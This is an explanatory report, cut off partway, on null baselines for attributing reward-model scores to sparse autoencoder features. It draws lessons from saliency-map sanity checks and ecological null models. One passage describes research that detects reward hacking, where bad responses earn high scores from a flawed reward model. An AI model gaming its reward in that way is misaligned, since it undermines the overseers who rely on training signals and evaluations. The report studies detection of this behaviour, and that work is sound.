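# Null baselines for attributing reward model scores to features

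## Reward models, features and the scores that link them

A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives one score to each pair of prompt and response. Companies use these scores to train chat assistants through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more common. If the reward model scores long answers highly because they are long, the assistant learns to write long answers.

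A reward model's score is a single number. To explain it, researchers look inside the model for features, which are internal patterns that respond to something recognisable in the text, and measure how much each feature raises or lowers the score. This measurement is called an attribution. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a 7-billion-parameter reward model, illustrates the hoped-for result with a hypothetical example in which curse words lower the reward and wedding-related words raise it.

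Ranking thousands of candidate features will always produce a top ten, and a reader can usually think of an explanation for those ten even if they ranked highest by chance. A null baseline guards against this error. The analyst removes the relation under study, for instance by replacing the features with random directions, then repeats the whole analysis and checks whether the real result stands out from the null results.

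### Learning from preference pairs

Developers usually train a reward model by taking an ordinary language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a single-output layer called the reward head, and fitting the network to human comparisons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, one marked chosen (y_c) and the other rejected (y_r). The datasets are large; for example, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the reward models in *SAFER* on about 102,000 pairs from two safety collections.

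A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a pair of scores into a probability. In the form that appears in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), with this section's labels for the two responses, it reads:

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset:

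L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ]

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of 2 in favour of the rejected response gives a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13, so badly misordered pairs change the weights most during training.

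The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both scores for a given prompt leaves it unchanged. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, prove a matching result for a related training method, where comparisons determine a reward only up to an arbitrary amount that depends on the prompt. For attribution, this means that a feature that is equally active on both responses can add a lot to each score without contributing to the preference between them.

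### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each word or word piece at each layer. Individual entries in that vector seldom have a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that superposition is the cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

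A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to recover those directions from the activations. The variety that most reward model studies use is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models. It works in two steps. An encoder subtracts a bias from the activation h, multiplies by a matrix to get one number per feature, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero:

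f = TopK( W_enc (h − b_dec) )

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec

Here f_i is the activation of feature i on this input, d_i is its direction, and the set of all directions is the dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. This loss does not involve rewards, preferences or human concepts, so if a feature tracks apologies, it does so because representing apologies helps compress the activations.

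Some features have a clear meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found one in a small language model that responds almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model predict a following "s" less strongly. Other features are useless because they go dead, meaning that they stop activating on any text. Gao and colleagues found that this can happen to up to 90 per cent of a dictionary unless the training includes countermeasures.

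The rest of this report uses an example with a reward model whose activations have 4,096 entries (its width), an SAE with 16,384 features, and 2,000 preference pairs. These are ordinary sizes. Llama-3.1-8B, the base of several public reward models, has this width, and *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) pairs it with an SAE of 16,384 features. The SAE has four times as many feature directions as the activation space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

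Suppose also that k is 64, the value in Shi and colleagues' SAE, and that the analyst takes one activation per response, at its last token. The 4,000 responses then yield 256,000 non-zero feature activations, or fewer than 16 per feature on average. In real dictionaries, these activations are spread very unevenly, so many features will be active on only a handful of the responses or on none. Any claim about how those features affect the score will rest on very little text.

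### Splitting the score

The reward head is linear, which makes a reward model easier to take apart than a model that outputs a distribution over tens of thousands of words. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built an open-source library around this fact. The library, from April 2026, takes existing interpretability tools that project activations onto the vocabulary and points them at the head's weight vector w_r instead. The score is

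r = w_r·h + b

where h is the last activation and b a constant. Write the activation as its reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed, h = Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec + e, and substitute:

r = Σ_i f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·e + (w_r·b_dec + b)

Each feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with w_r. The error e contributes w_r·e, and the bracket is the same for every input. For a preference pair the bracket cancels:

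r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = Σ_i ( f_i(x, y_c) − f_i(x, y_r) ) (w_r·d_i) + w_r·(e_c − e_r)

where e_c and e_r are the errors on the two responses. The left side is the quantity that the Bradley-Terry loss trains.

An SAE's error term can matter to the reward score even when it is small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, or about 0.02 per cent. An SAE could therefore reconstruct 95 per cent of the squared length of h and still lose the entire component along w_r, which the reward head uses to compute the score. Training the reward model probably gives w_r a larger share than a random direction would have, but the ordinary SAE loss does not specifically preserve it. Reconstruction error can also matter in language models. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest SAE,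 the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a more lenient measure, the share of the loss recovered relative to deleting the activation.

Beigi and colleagues, who published the same decomposition two months before Nadaf, reduced the error by adding a penalty to the SAE's loss, λ(w_r·h − w_r·ĥ)², so that the reconstruction has to preserve the score as well as the activation. The feature contributions then add up to nearly the whole score. But the penalty also makes the dictionary depend on the head, so large values of w_r·d_i may partly reflect the penalty, and a random comparison that ignores it would be too easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues made the SAE part of the reward model. Their model drops all layers after the SAE and computes the score as a weighted sum of the feature activations, which leaves no error term.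 However, it is trained separately, so its weights do not explain the scores of an existing reward model.

Decoder-only models of this kind rescale the final activation just before the head, which limits the algebra. Llama models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiply each entry by a learned gain. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of w_r and accepts the small inconsistency this causes. An analyst who wants exact figures can multiply the gains into w_r once and divide by the root-mean-square size of h on each input. The divisor is the same for every feature on a given response, so it doesn't change their order within that response, but it does change comparisons between responses.

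For the formula to be exact, the SAE must also sit at the end of the network. Shi and colleagues placed theirs three quarters of the way up. At that depth, w_r·d_i captures only the feature's direct effect on the head, and the remaining layers can amplify, cancel or redirect the feature's signal.

Nadaf ran other parts of the library on two public reward models of 8 billion parameters, including a comparison of w_r with directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity. The library also includes code to train a TopK SAE and rank its features by w_r·d_i. Nadaf proposes running that analysis on real reward models but had not yet done so. The experiment would test whether a few features have much larger values of w_r·d_i than the rest, and whether the top few features account for most of the variation in held-out scores. Beigi and colleagues come closest to answering these questions, but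 they studied reward networks that they had reconstructed from the behaviour of trained assistants. Answers to both questions would also need to be compared with a baseline, since even among 16,384 random directions, some would have larger values of w_r·d_i than others by chance.

### Four ways to score a feature

Researchers use several different numbers to say that a feature "matters" to a reward model, and the numbers make different claims.

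Head alignment is w_r·d_i, or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. SAE training usually fixes every d_i at length one, so both versions rank the features identically. The sign of the alignment gives the direction the score would move if the feature became more active and nothing else changed. Computing head alignment for the whole dictionary takes one matrix-vector multiplication, with no text and no run of the model. The result doesn't depend on whether a feature is ever active, so a dead feature can rank first.

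A feature's contribution, f_i (w_r·d_i), is meant to measure its share of the score for one prompt and response. To rank features, an analyst averages each feature's contribution over many responses. A feature that is always active at about the same strength can have a large average contribution but almost no influence on which response scores higher.

Preference contrast is f_i(x, y_c) − f_i(x, y_r), averaged over pairs. Shi and colleagues use a scaled version. They add up a feature's activation over all the chosen responses, giving H_i⁺, and over all the rejected ones, giving H_i⁻, and compute

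s_i = (H_i⁺ − H_i⁻) / (H_i⁺ + H_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average of H_i⁺ + H_i⁻ across the dictionary and stops rare features from getting extreme values. The claim here is an association between the feature and the human labels. Neither w_r nor the score appears in the formula. Someone could swap the reward head for a random vector and every preference contrast would stay exactly as it was, provided the layers below stayed the same.

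Ablation effect is the change in the score when the analyst removes the feature and runs the rest of the model again. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines it for language models by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation at each position except the first. The SAE's error is left in place so that the change comes from the feature alone and not from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The ablation effect is a causal measure of how much the model's output on a given input depends on the feature. It takes more compute than the other scores because each pair of feature and input needs its own run. A faster estimate multiplies −f_i d_i by the gradient of the output, which one backward pass per input gives for all features at once. At the last layer, with no rescaling, the gradient of a reward model's score is w_r, so the ablation effect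 is the feature contribution with its sign reversed.

They differ in earlier layers. For example, suppose a middle layer has three features, A, B and C, with activations a, b and c. The direct route to the head contributes 2a + 0.5b + 0.3c to the score. Later layers add 6a, because they also read feature A, and max(0, 2.8 − 0.5b), a backup that switches on when feature B is weak. On the chosen response the activations are 0.5, 6 and 5, for a score of 8.5. On the rejected response they are 0, 6 and 1, for a score of 3.3.

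| Attribution score | A | B | C | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head alignment | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Feature contribution (chosen response) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | B, C, A |
| Preference contrast | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | C, A, B |
| Ablation effect (chosen response) | −4.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | A, C, B |

All four rankings differ, even without noise or arithmetic errors. Feature B has the largest contribution, but it is equally active on both responses, and the backup replaces nearly all of that contribution when B is removed. Feature C separates the two responses best but has the weakest link to the head. The score depends most on feature A, even though it is barely active.

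Guo and colleagues measured how often this happens in language models rather than reward models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four models, the gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of the ablation effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where there was an effect. The correlation between feature and output predicted it correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent. This is worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and many of the features were inactive at the final token, the only position where they measured the correlation.

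Reward models probably have the same blind spot. The head reads the last token, but a feature that is active in the middle of a response can still affect the head's input through the layers in between. Nadaf found a related gap in reward models between the linear attributions of whole layers' components and the effects of intervening on them.

A sentence such as "this feature drives the reward" can therefore express any of four claims. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so the comparison used to test the sentence has to match the intended claim.

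### Nulls, test statistics and draws

A null is a procedure that destroys the claimed relation and keeps other, stated properties fixed. A test statistic is a number that measures that relation. A null draw is one randomized copy of the data that the null produces, put through the same analysis as the real data. The analyst makes many draws and looks at where the real statistic falls among the statistics from those draws.

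Suppose one feature in the running example is more active on the chosen response than on the rejected one in 1,080 of the 2,000 pairs. This count is the statistic. To test whether the feature is related to human preference, the analyst tosses a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as chosen. The texts, activations, dictionary and pairing stay fixed. One draw consists of 2,000 tosses and the resulting count. If the feature differs between the responses in every pair, the counts will centre on 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 22, and only about one draw in 5,000 will reach 1,080.

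That looks decisive if the analyst named the feature in advance. But if all 16,384 features behaved like this one, about three would reach 1,080 by chance. An analyst who searched the dictionary and reported the best feature has computed a different statistic, the highest count among all 16,384 features, and has to run the same search on each null draw and record the highest count.

Beigi and colleagues look for features that help bad responses earn high scores, a failure called reward hacking. Their statistic is a feature's average contribution on a set of known hacked responses, expressed in standard deviations above its average on ordinary ones. Their null hypothesis is that the hacked responses are no different from a random sample. To test it, they draw the same number of responses at random from the SAE's training data and recompute the statistic, typically repeating this 1,000 times.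 The p-value is the share of draws whose statistic matches or exceeds that of the hacked responses, and they then correct for the number of features tested.

A feature that passes does contribute unusually much on the hacked responses. But every draw uses the same reward network, head and dictionary, so the test cannot show that the SAE's features are better than random directions. Random directions also respond more to some kinds of text than to others, so some of them could pass too.

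## What the sanity checks for saliency maps showed

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered convincing but empty attributions well before reward models became a subject of study. Their usual tool is the saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it matters to the classifier's decision. By 2018 there were many methods for computing these maps, and people often chose between them by how sensible the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps would look just as sensible if the classifier had learned nothing. Most of the work that followed dates from before 2025 and concerns small image networks, so it is not evidence about today's models, but the arguments about what such a test can prove apply to any attribution.

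### Two randomization tests

The model parameter randomization test compares two saliency maps for the same image, one from a trained network and one from the same network after some or all of its learned weights have been replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this in three ways. Full randomization replaces every weight. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works towards the input, with a new map at each step. Independent randomization replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which helps locate the layers the map depends on. In their largest experiment, they used 17 steps to randomize Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.

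The data randomization test keeps the images and shuffles their labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on the shuffled sets until the networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the training labels. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, so their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same map in both cases, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

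To measure how similar two maps are, they used four numbers:

- the Spearman rank correlation of the pixel scores, with signs kept
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each map

The methods fared very differently. In the table, a ReLU is a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

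| Method | Score for a pixel | Outcome in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to the pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Depended on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on a path from a blank image to the real one, times the difference between the two images | Depended on the measure |
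| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

In one of the failures, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with completely random weights.

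Part of the 2018 result came from a bug, confirmed by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) in *When Explanations Lie*, that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The conclusion still held after the correction, because in their own runs the maps did not change when they randomized the last layer.

### Why a random network can draw a bird

An edge detector is a simple filter that highlights sharp transitions in an image. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. They explained the resemblance with a network of one layer, which slides a 3×3 filter w over a grey image x, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

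l(x) = Σ_ij max(0, (w∗x)_ij)

Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Nine units surround each pixel and each is on or off, so the gradient can take at most 512 values. Inside a uniform patch of sky every pixel has the same pattern of active units and therefore the same gradient. At the outline of a bird the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens for random filters as well as trained ones. A viewer who expects the bird's outline to matter will then take the map as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that something similar might hold for deeper networks.

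Their other worked case is a linear model, f(x) = w·x. The gradient is w itself, so new random weights give a completely new map and the method passes. Integrated gradients with a baseline image x̄ gives

(x − x̄) ⊙ w

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (The 2018 derivation has an extra factor of one half, which does not follow from the method's definition but makes no difference to the argument.) With random weights this product is a noisy copy of the input, so the image remains visible.

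A model with four pixels shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Let the image be x = (0, 0, 4, 1) and the baseline black. The trained weights are (1, −2, 0.5, −1), and the random weights, (0.5, −1, −1, 2), are orthogonal to them. The maps are (0, 0, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −4, 2). Their rank correlation is −1 if the analyst keeps the signs, but 1, a clear failure of the sanity check, if the analyst drops them, because both maps then rank the pixels in the same order.

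### Signs and shared zeros

This ambiguity had already caused a dispute. Earlier in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

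The rank correlation between the two maps was high partly because it was computed on absolute values and included pixels that had to score zero. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, that covers nearly 80 per cent of a typical handwritten digit image. In absolute value, these pixels tie at the bottom of both maps whatever the networks compute. If a share z of the entries is zero in both maps and the order of the rest is unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is still about 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8.

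Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The correlation fell, but levelled off at about 0.4, because both maps are still multiplied by the same pixel values. Multiplying the same images by pairs of random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, so the trained and random networks' maps were about as similar as two maps made from random vectors. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

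In response, the longer paper reported the correlation both with and without signs. It also calibrated all four measures by comparing saliency maps with random noise, which gave values within 0.005 of zero. This calibration is weak for a method that multiplies by the input, because the maps from a trained and a random network share the image, while noise shares nothing with it. Sundararajan and Taly's 0.424 is the better reference value for their measure.

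### Maps that lose the last layer

The failure of guided backpropagation has a different cause. Sixt and colleagues studied methods that replace the gradient with a custom relevance score and pass it backwards through the network by modified rules. Many of these rules keep only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector.

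Repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how vectors converge in direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at right angles. After one multiplication they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. The cosine rises to 0.976 after two multiplications and 0.997 after three. The last layer of a deep network determines which class it predicts, but by the time the relevance reaches the pixels, that layer's contribution has nearly vanished except for its overall size and sign.

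Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by asking for explanations of the wrong class. One of the positive-only rules gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of a cat and a dog. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem because its rule lets positive and negative relevance mix. Guided backpropagation fails for a related reason, since it discards negative gradients at every ReLU.

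Researchers still debate how to interpret these maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they represent the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each input. This interpretation makes similar maps before and after randomization less surprising, but it also means the maps don't provide the scores that most users want. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks.

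### The task and the model also affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that similar maps need not be a fault of the method. An image of a handwritten digit contains a digit and nothing else. A good map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The task affects both the trained network and the images on which the analyst compares the maps, so it confounds the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore averaged over tasks:

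Λ(x) = Σ_t ( S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ) · P(T = t | X = x)

S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The 2018 test used only the ordinary task for each set of images.

They then built tasks where the correct map is known. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the picture for a random network, so it passed the check. The plain gradient also passed.

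This shows that the choice of task can make a usable method fail. It does not refute Sixt and colleagues' criticism of guided backpropagation, because a random network differs from a trained one in every layer, so a map can change because of the early layers and still ignore the last one. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye on selected examples, the practice that the sanity checks were meant to replace. They warned more generally that if methods as different as these both pass, passing may be too weak a condition to help anyone choose a method.

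Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, extended the test to language, which is closer to the reward model case. They computed integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x̄). On images, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, both versions passed, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Each word enters the model as a long vector, and the analyst adds up the scores of its entries to get one score per word, which mostly cancels the pattern of the input.

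They concluded that the findings for images do not carry over directly to text, but their appendix weakens this contrast. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the correlation for integrated gradients was near zero on images as well as on text. Much of the apparent difference therefore comes from using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text.

Sanity check results also depend on the network's architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On a subjective scale of sensitivity, all four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. The detector with the highest scores contained no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation, which removes negative gradients at ReLUs, was the same as the plain gradient. On a third detector, guided backpropagation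 produced a checkerboard pattern before and after randomization, which raised the SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

### Noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that it is misleading to rank methods by how much their maps change after randomization, with larger changes counted as better. SSIM contains the covariance between two patches, which is zero for independent noise, so a method that ignores the network and outputs random numbers will get a near-perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

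Cascading randomization from the output downwards also preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a randomized layer, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. The most active regions before randomization will usually still dominate afterwards, so an accurate map should still highlight them. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should have changed little.

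They also compared the ranking with an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient on this test, the reverse of the 2018 order. They acknowledged that occlusion has a weakness too, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data. They did not dispute that explanations should depend on the network's weights. They recommended using the randomization test only to decide whether a map changes at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

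Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes from the input upwards. This made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, and narrowed the largest gap between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their Efficient version does without a similarity measure. It computes the entropy ξ of the distribution of scores in a map, which is higher when the scores are more evenly spread over their range, and reports the relative rise after full randomization:

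q = ( ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map and ê the map from the random network. A generator of random maps has about the same entropy both times and scores near zero.

The Efficient version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient. In each of 16 combinations of data, network and methods, at least one of the repaired tests was more reliable than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs. Random maps still did not always rank last. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no version that Binder and colleagues recommend. After six years of refinement, the test could no longer separate the methods that it had at first seemed to separate clearly.

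### What carries over to reward models

Researchers now use null comparisons of this kind on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied attention heads, the components that copy information between words. Each head writes a value vector for every word and outputs a weighted sum of them. The output tends to point in the same direction as the current word's own value vector, which had suggested that this part of the output was redundant. Basavaraj and Kumar replaced the word's own vector with one from a random earlier word in the same text. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the cosine was 0.340 with the word's own vector and 0.198 with the replacement. Across nine models, the null accounted for 48 to 63 per cent of the alignment.

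For reward models, the closest match to the 2018 dispute is the feature contribution, f_i (w_r·d_i). It is an activation times a gradient, and the activation is a common factor when heads are compared, as the input is in gradient × input. In the running example, 64 of the 16,384 features are active on a response. If an analyst replaces w_r with a random vector, the same 64 features have non-zero contributions and the other 16,320 tie at zero. By the formula for shared zeros, the rank correlation of the absolute contributions exceeds 0.9999 even if the two orderings of the 64 are unrelated. The expected correlation of the signed contributions is about zero, so an analyst could reach opposite conclusions about the same attribution depending on which number they report. Restricting the comparison to the 64 active features removes the ties but not the shared activations, so the reference value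 should come from pairs of random heads, as Sundararajan and Taly's did for images.

Head alignment, by contrast, changes whenever w_r changes, so it passes this test automatically, as the gradient of a linear model does. It would pass just as well with a dictionary of random directions. Preference contrast ignores the head, so it automatically fails, but this matters only if the claim is that the feature affects the score. Testing a claim about human preference requires random labels instead.

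Noise can also make an attribution look sensitive to the model. A ranking based on a few active responses per feature will change after randomization, but it would also change if the analyst drew new responses. Basavaraj and Kumar's method offers a way to check this. They measured each effect on two halves of their texts and correlated the results. For the effect of removing the aligned component from single heads, the correlation was 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. An analyst with 2,000 preference pairs can split them in the same way. If the trained model's feature rankings from the two halves correlate at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 between the rankings before and after randomization is little evidence that the attribution depends on what the model learned.

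## Choose what the null randomizes and what it holds fixed

The meaning of a result depends on both what the null randomizes and what it holds fixed. Ecologists have argued about these choices since the 1970s. Their data are tables showing which species live on which islands. A table of which features are active on which responses has almost the same form. Neuroscientists later ran into the same problem with brain maps and gene lists.

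### Birds that never share an island

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published an analysis of 147 land bird species on 50 islands in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. He noticed that some pairs of species never occurred on the same island. Ecologists call such a pair a checkerboard. Diamond took checkerboards as evidence that the two species compete and keep each other out.

Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected in 1979 that some pairs of species would never share an island even if each settled islands independently of the others. To find out how many, they randomly shuffled tables of which species lived on which islands, keeping fixed the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island. Many of the real tables looked much like the shuffled ones, so they concluded that such patterns could not establish Diamond's rules. Gotelli (2000),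 in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, wrote that the dispute that followed had lasted more than twenty years "with no end in sight".

Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982. They argued, among other things, that a count over all pairs of species dilutes any effect, because it mixes the few pairs that might compete, such as two fruit pigeons, with thousands that never would. They also objected to the totals that the shuffle preserved. If competition has already confined a species to three islands, its total of three is a result of competition, and every null draw keeps that total. Robert Colwell and David Winkler later named this the Narcissus effect. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, defines it as a null that includes the effect it should reveal.

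The bird data became available only in 2001. Collins, Simberloff and Connor (2011), in *Binary matrices and checkerboard distributions of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago*, then ran the test on 154 species and 31 islands. Two of the three had started the dispute, and the overall result went against their side. The real table contained 1,516 checkerboards, while the shuffled tables averaged 1,221 with a standard deviation of 97. But 98 per cent of the real checkerboards paired birds from different genera, which are less likely to compete. Pairs from the same genus formed 27 checkerboards, against an expected 13.2.

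That excess shrank as the null became stricter. Birds seldom cross between the island groups, so Collins and colleagues ran a version that placed each species only within the groups where it occurs. The expected number of checkerboards rose from 13.2 to 19.5. In a separate analysis, they left out the "supertramps", species that live only on islands with few other species. With the supertramps on Diamond's list removed, 11 checkerboards remained, compared with 12.2 expected under the null. Leaving these birds out removes a false signal if they simply prefer the habitats of small islands, but it removes the effect Diamond described if competitors drove them off the larger ones.

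### One swap and nine nulls

The shuffle that preserves both sets of totals consists of many small swaps. The computer looks for two species and two sites where each species occupies one site and the sites differ, and exchanges them. This example comes from a table of five species and six sites in Gotelli's comparison of nulls, where 1 means that a species is present:

| | Site 1, before | Site 5, before | Site 1, after | Site 5, after |
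|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each species still occupies as many sites as before, and each site still holds as many species, but the combinations of species that share sites have changed. In the full table, species C now shares site 1 with species E, so the number of checkerboard pairs falls from four to three.

A less brittle statistic than this count is the C-score. For two species that occupy S_i and S_k sites and share Q of them, it is

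(S_i − Q)(S_k − Q)

averaged over all pairs. It is high when species tend to avoid each other, even if they sometimes meet. In the example it falls from 1.7 to 1.6 after the swap.

Preserving both totals is only one option. Gotelli compared nine nulls, which treat the species totals and the site totals in one of three ways. A null can ignore the real totals and make every species or site equally likely, use them as probabilities, or reproduce them exactly. To measure false alarms, Gotelli built random tables from the totals of a real one, with 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, and counted how often each null declared them non-random. Each test allowed 5 per cent in either tail, so a sound null should do this in about 0.10 of cases. The averages over several statistics were:

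| | Sites equally likely | Sites weighted by their totals | Site totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Species weighted by their totals | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Species totals fixed | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The bottom row is far better than the others because real tables contain a few common species and many rare ones. A null that gives every species about the same number of sites produces tables unlike the real one, whether or not the species interact. Ecologists call a null's tendency to reject random data the Jack Horner effect. Adding constraints doesn't always help, since fixing the site totals while leaving the species equally likely raised the false alarm rate from 0.49 to 0.70.

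The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. The real finch table has a C-score of 3.79. Draws from the unconstrained null average 7.21, which suggests that the finches share islands unusually often. Draws with both totals fixed average 2.75, and fewer than one in a thousand is as extreme as the real table, which suggests instead that the finches avoid each other.

Gotelli's benchmark is partly circular, because three of the four recipes for "random" tables kept the species totals fixed, which favours nulls that do the same. The other half of the comparison is more convincing, because it tests whether fixing totals hides real patterns. Gotelli gradually scrambled a table of 20 species and 20 sites in which 100 of the 190 species pairs were perfect checkerboards. The C-score with species and site totals fixed detected the pattern until about half of the entries had moved. The simple count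 of checkerboards stopped detecting it much sooner.

A result that passes this null is still hard to interpret. Ulrich and Gotelli found in *Pattern detection in null model analysis* (2013) that any table with pairs of species that avoid each other can be reordered to highlight pairs that occur together. The same table can therefore test as both segregated and aggregated under this null. They concluded that earlier claims of segregation across whole tables were in doubt, including those that relied on the combination Gotelli had recommended in 2000. They suggested breaking the pattern down into individual pairs.

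### From species to features

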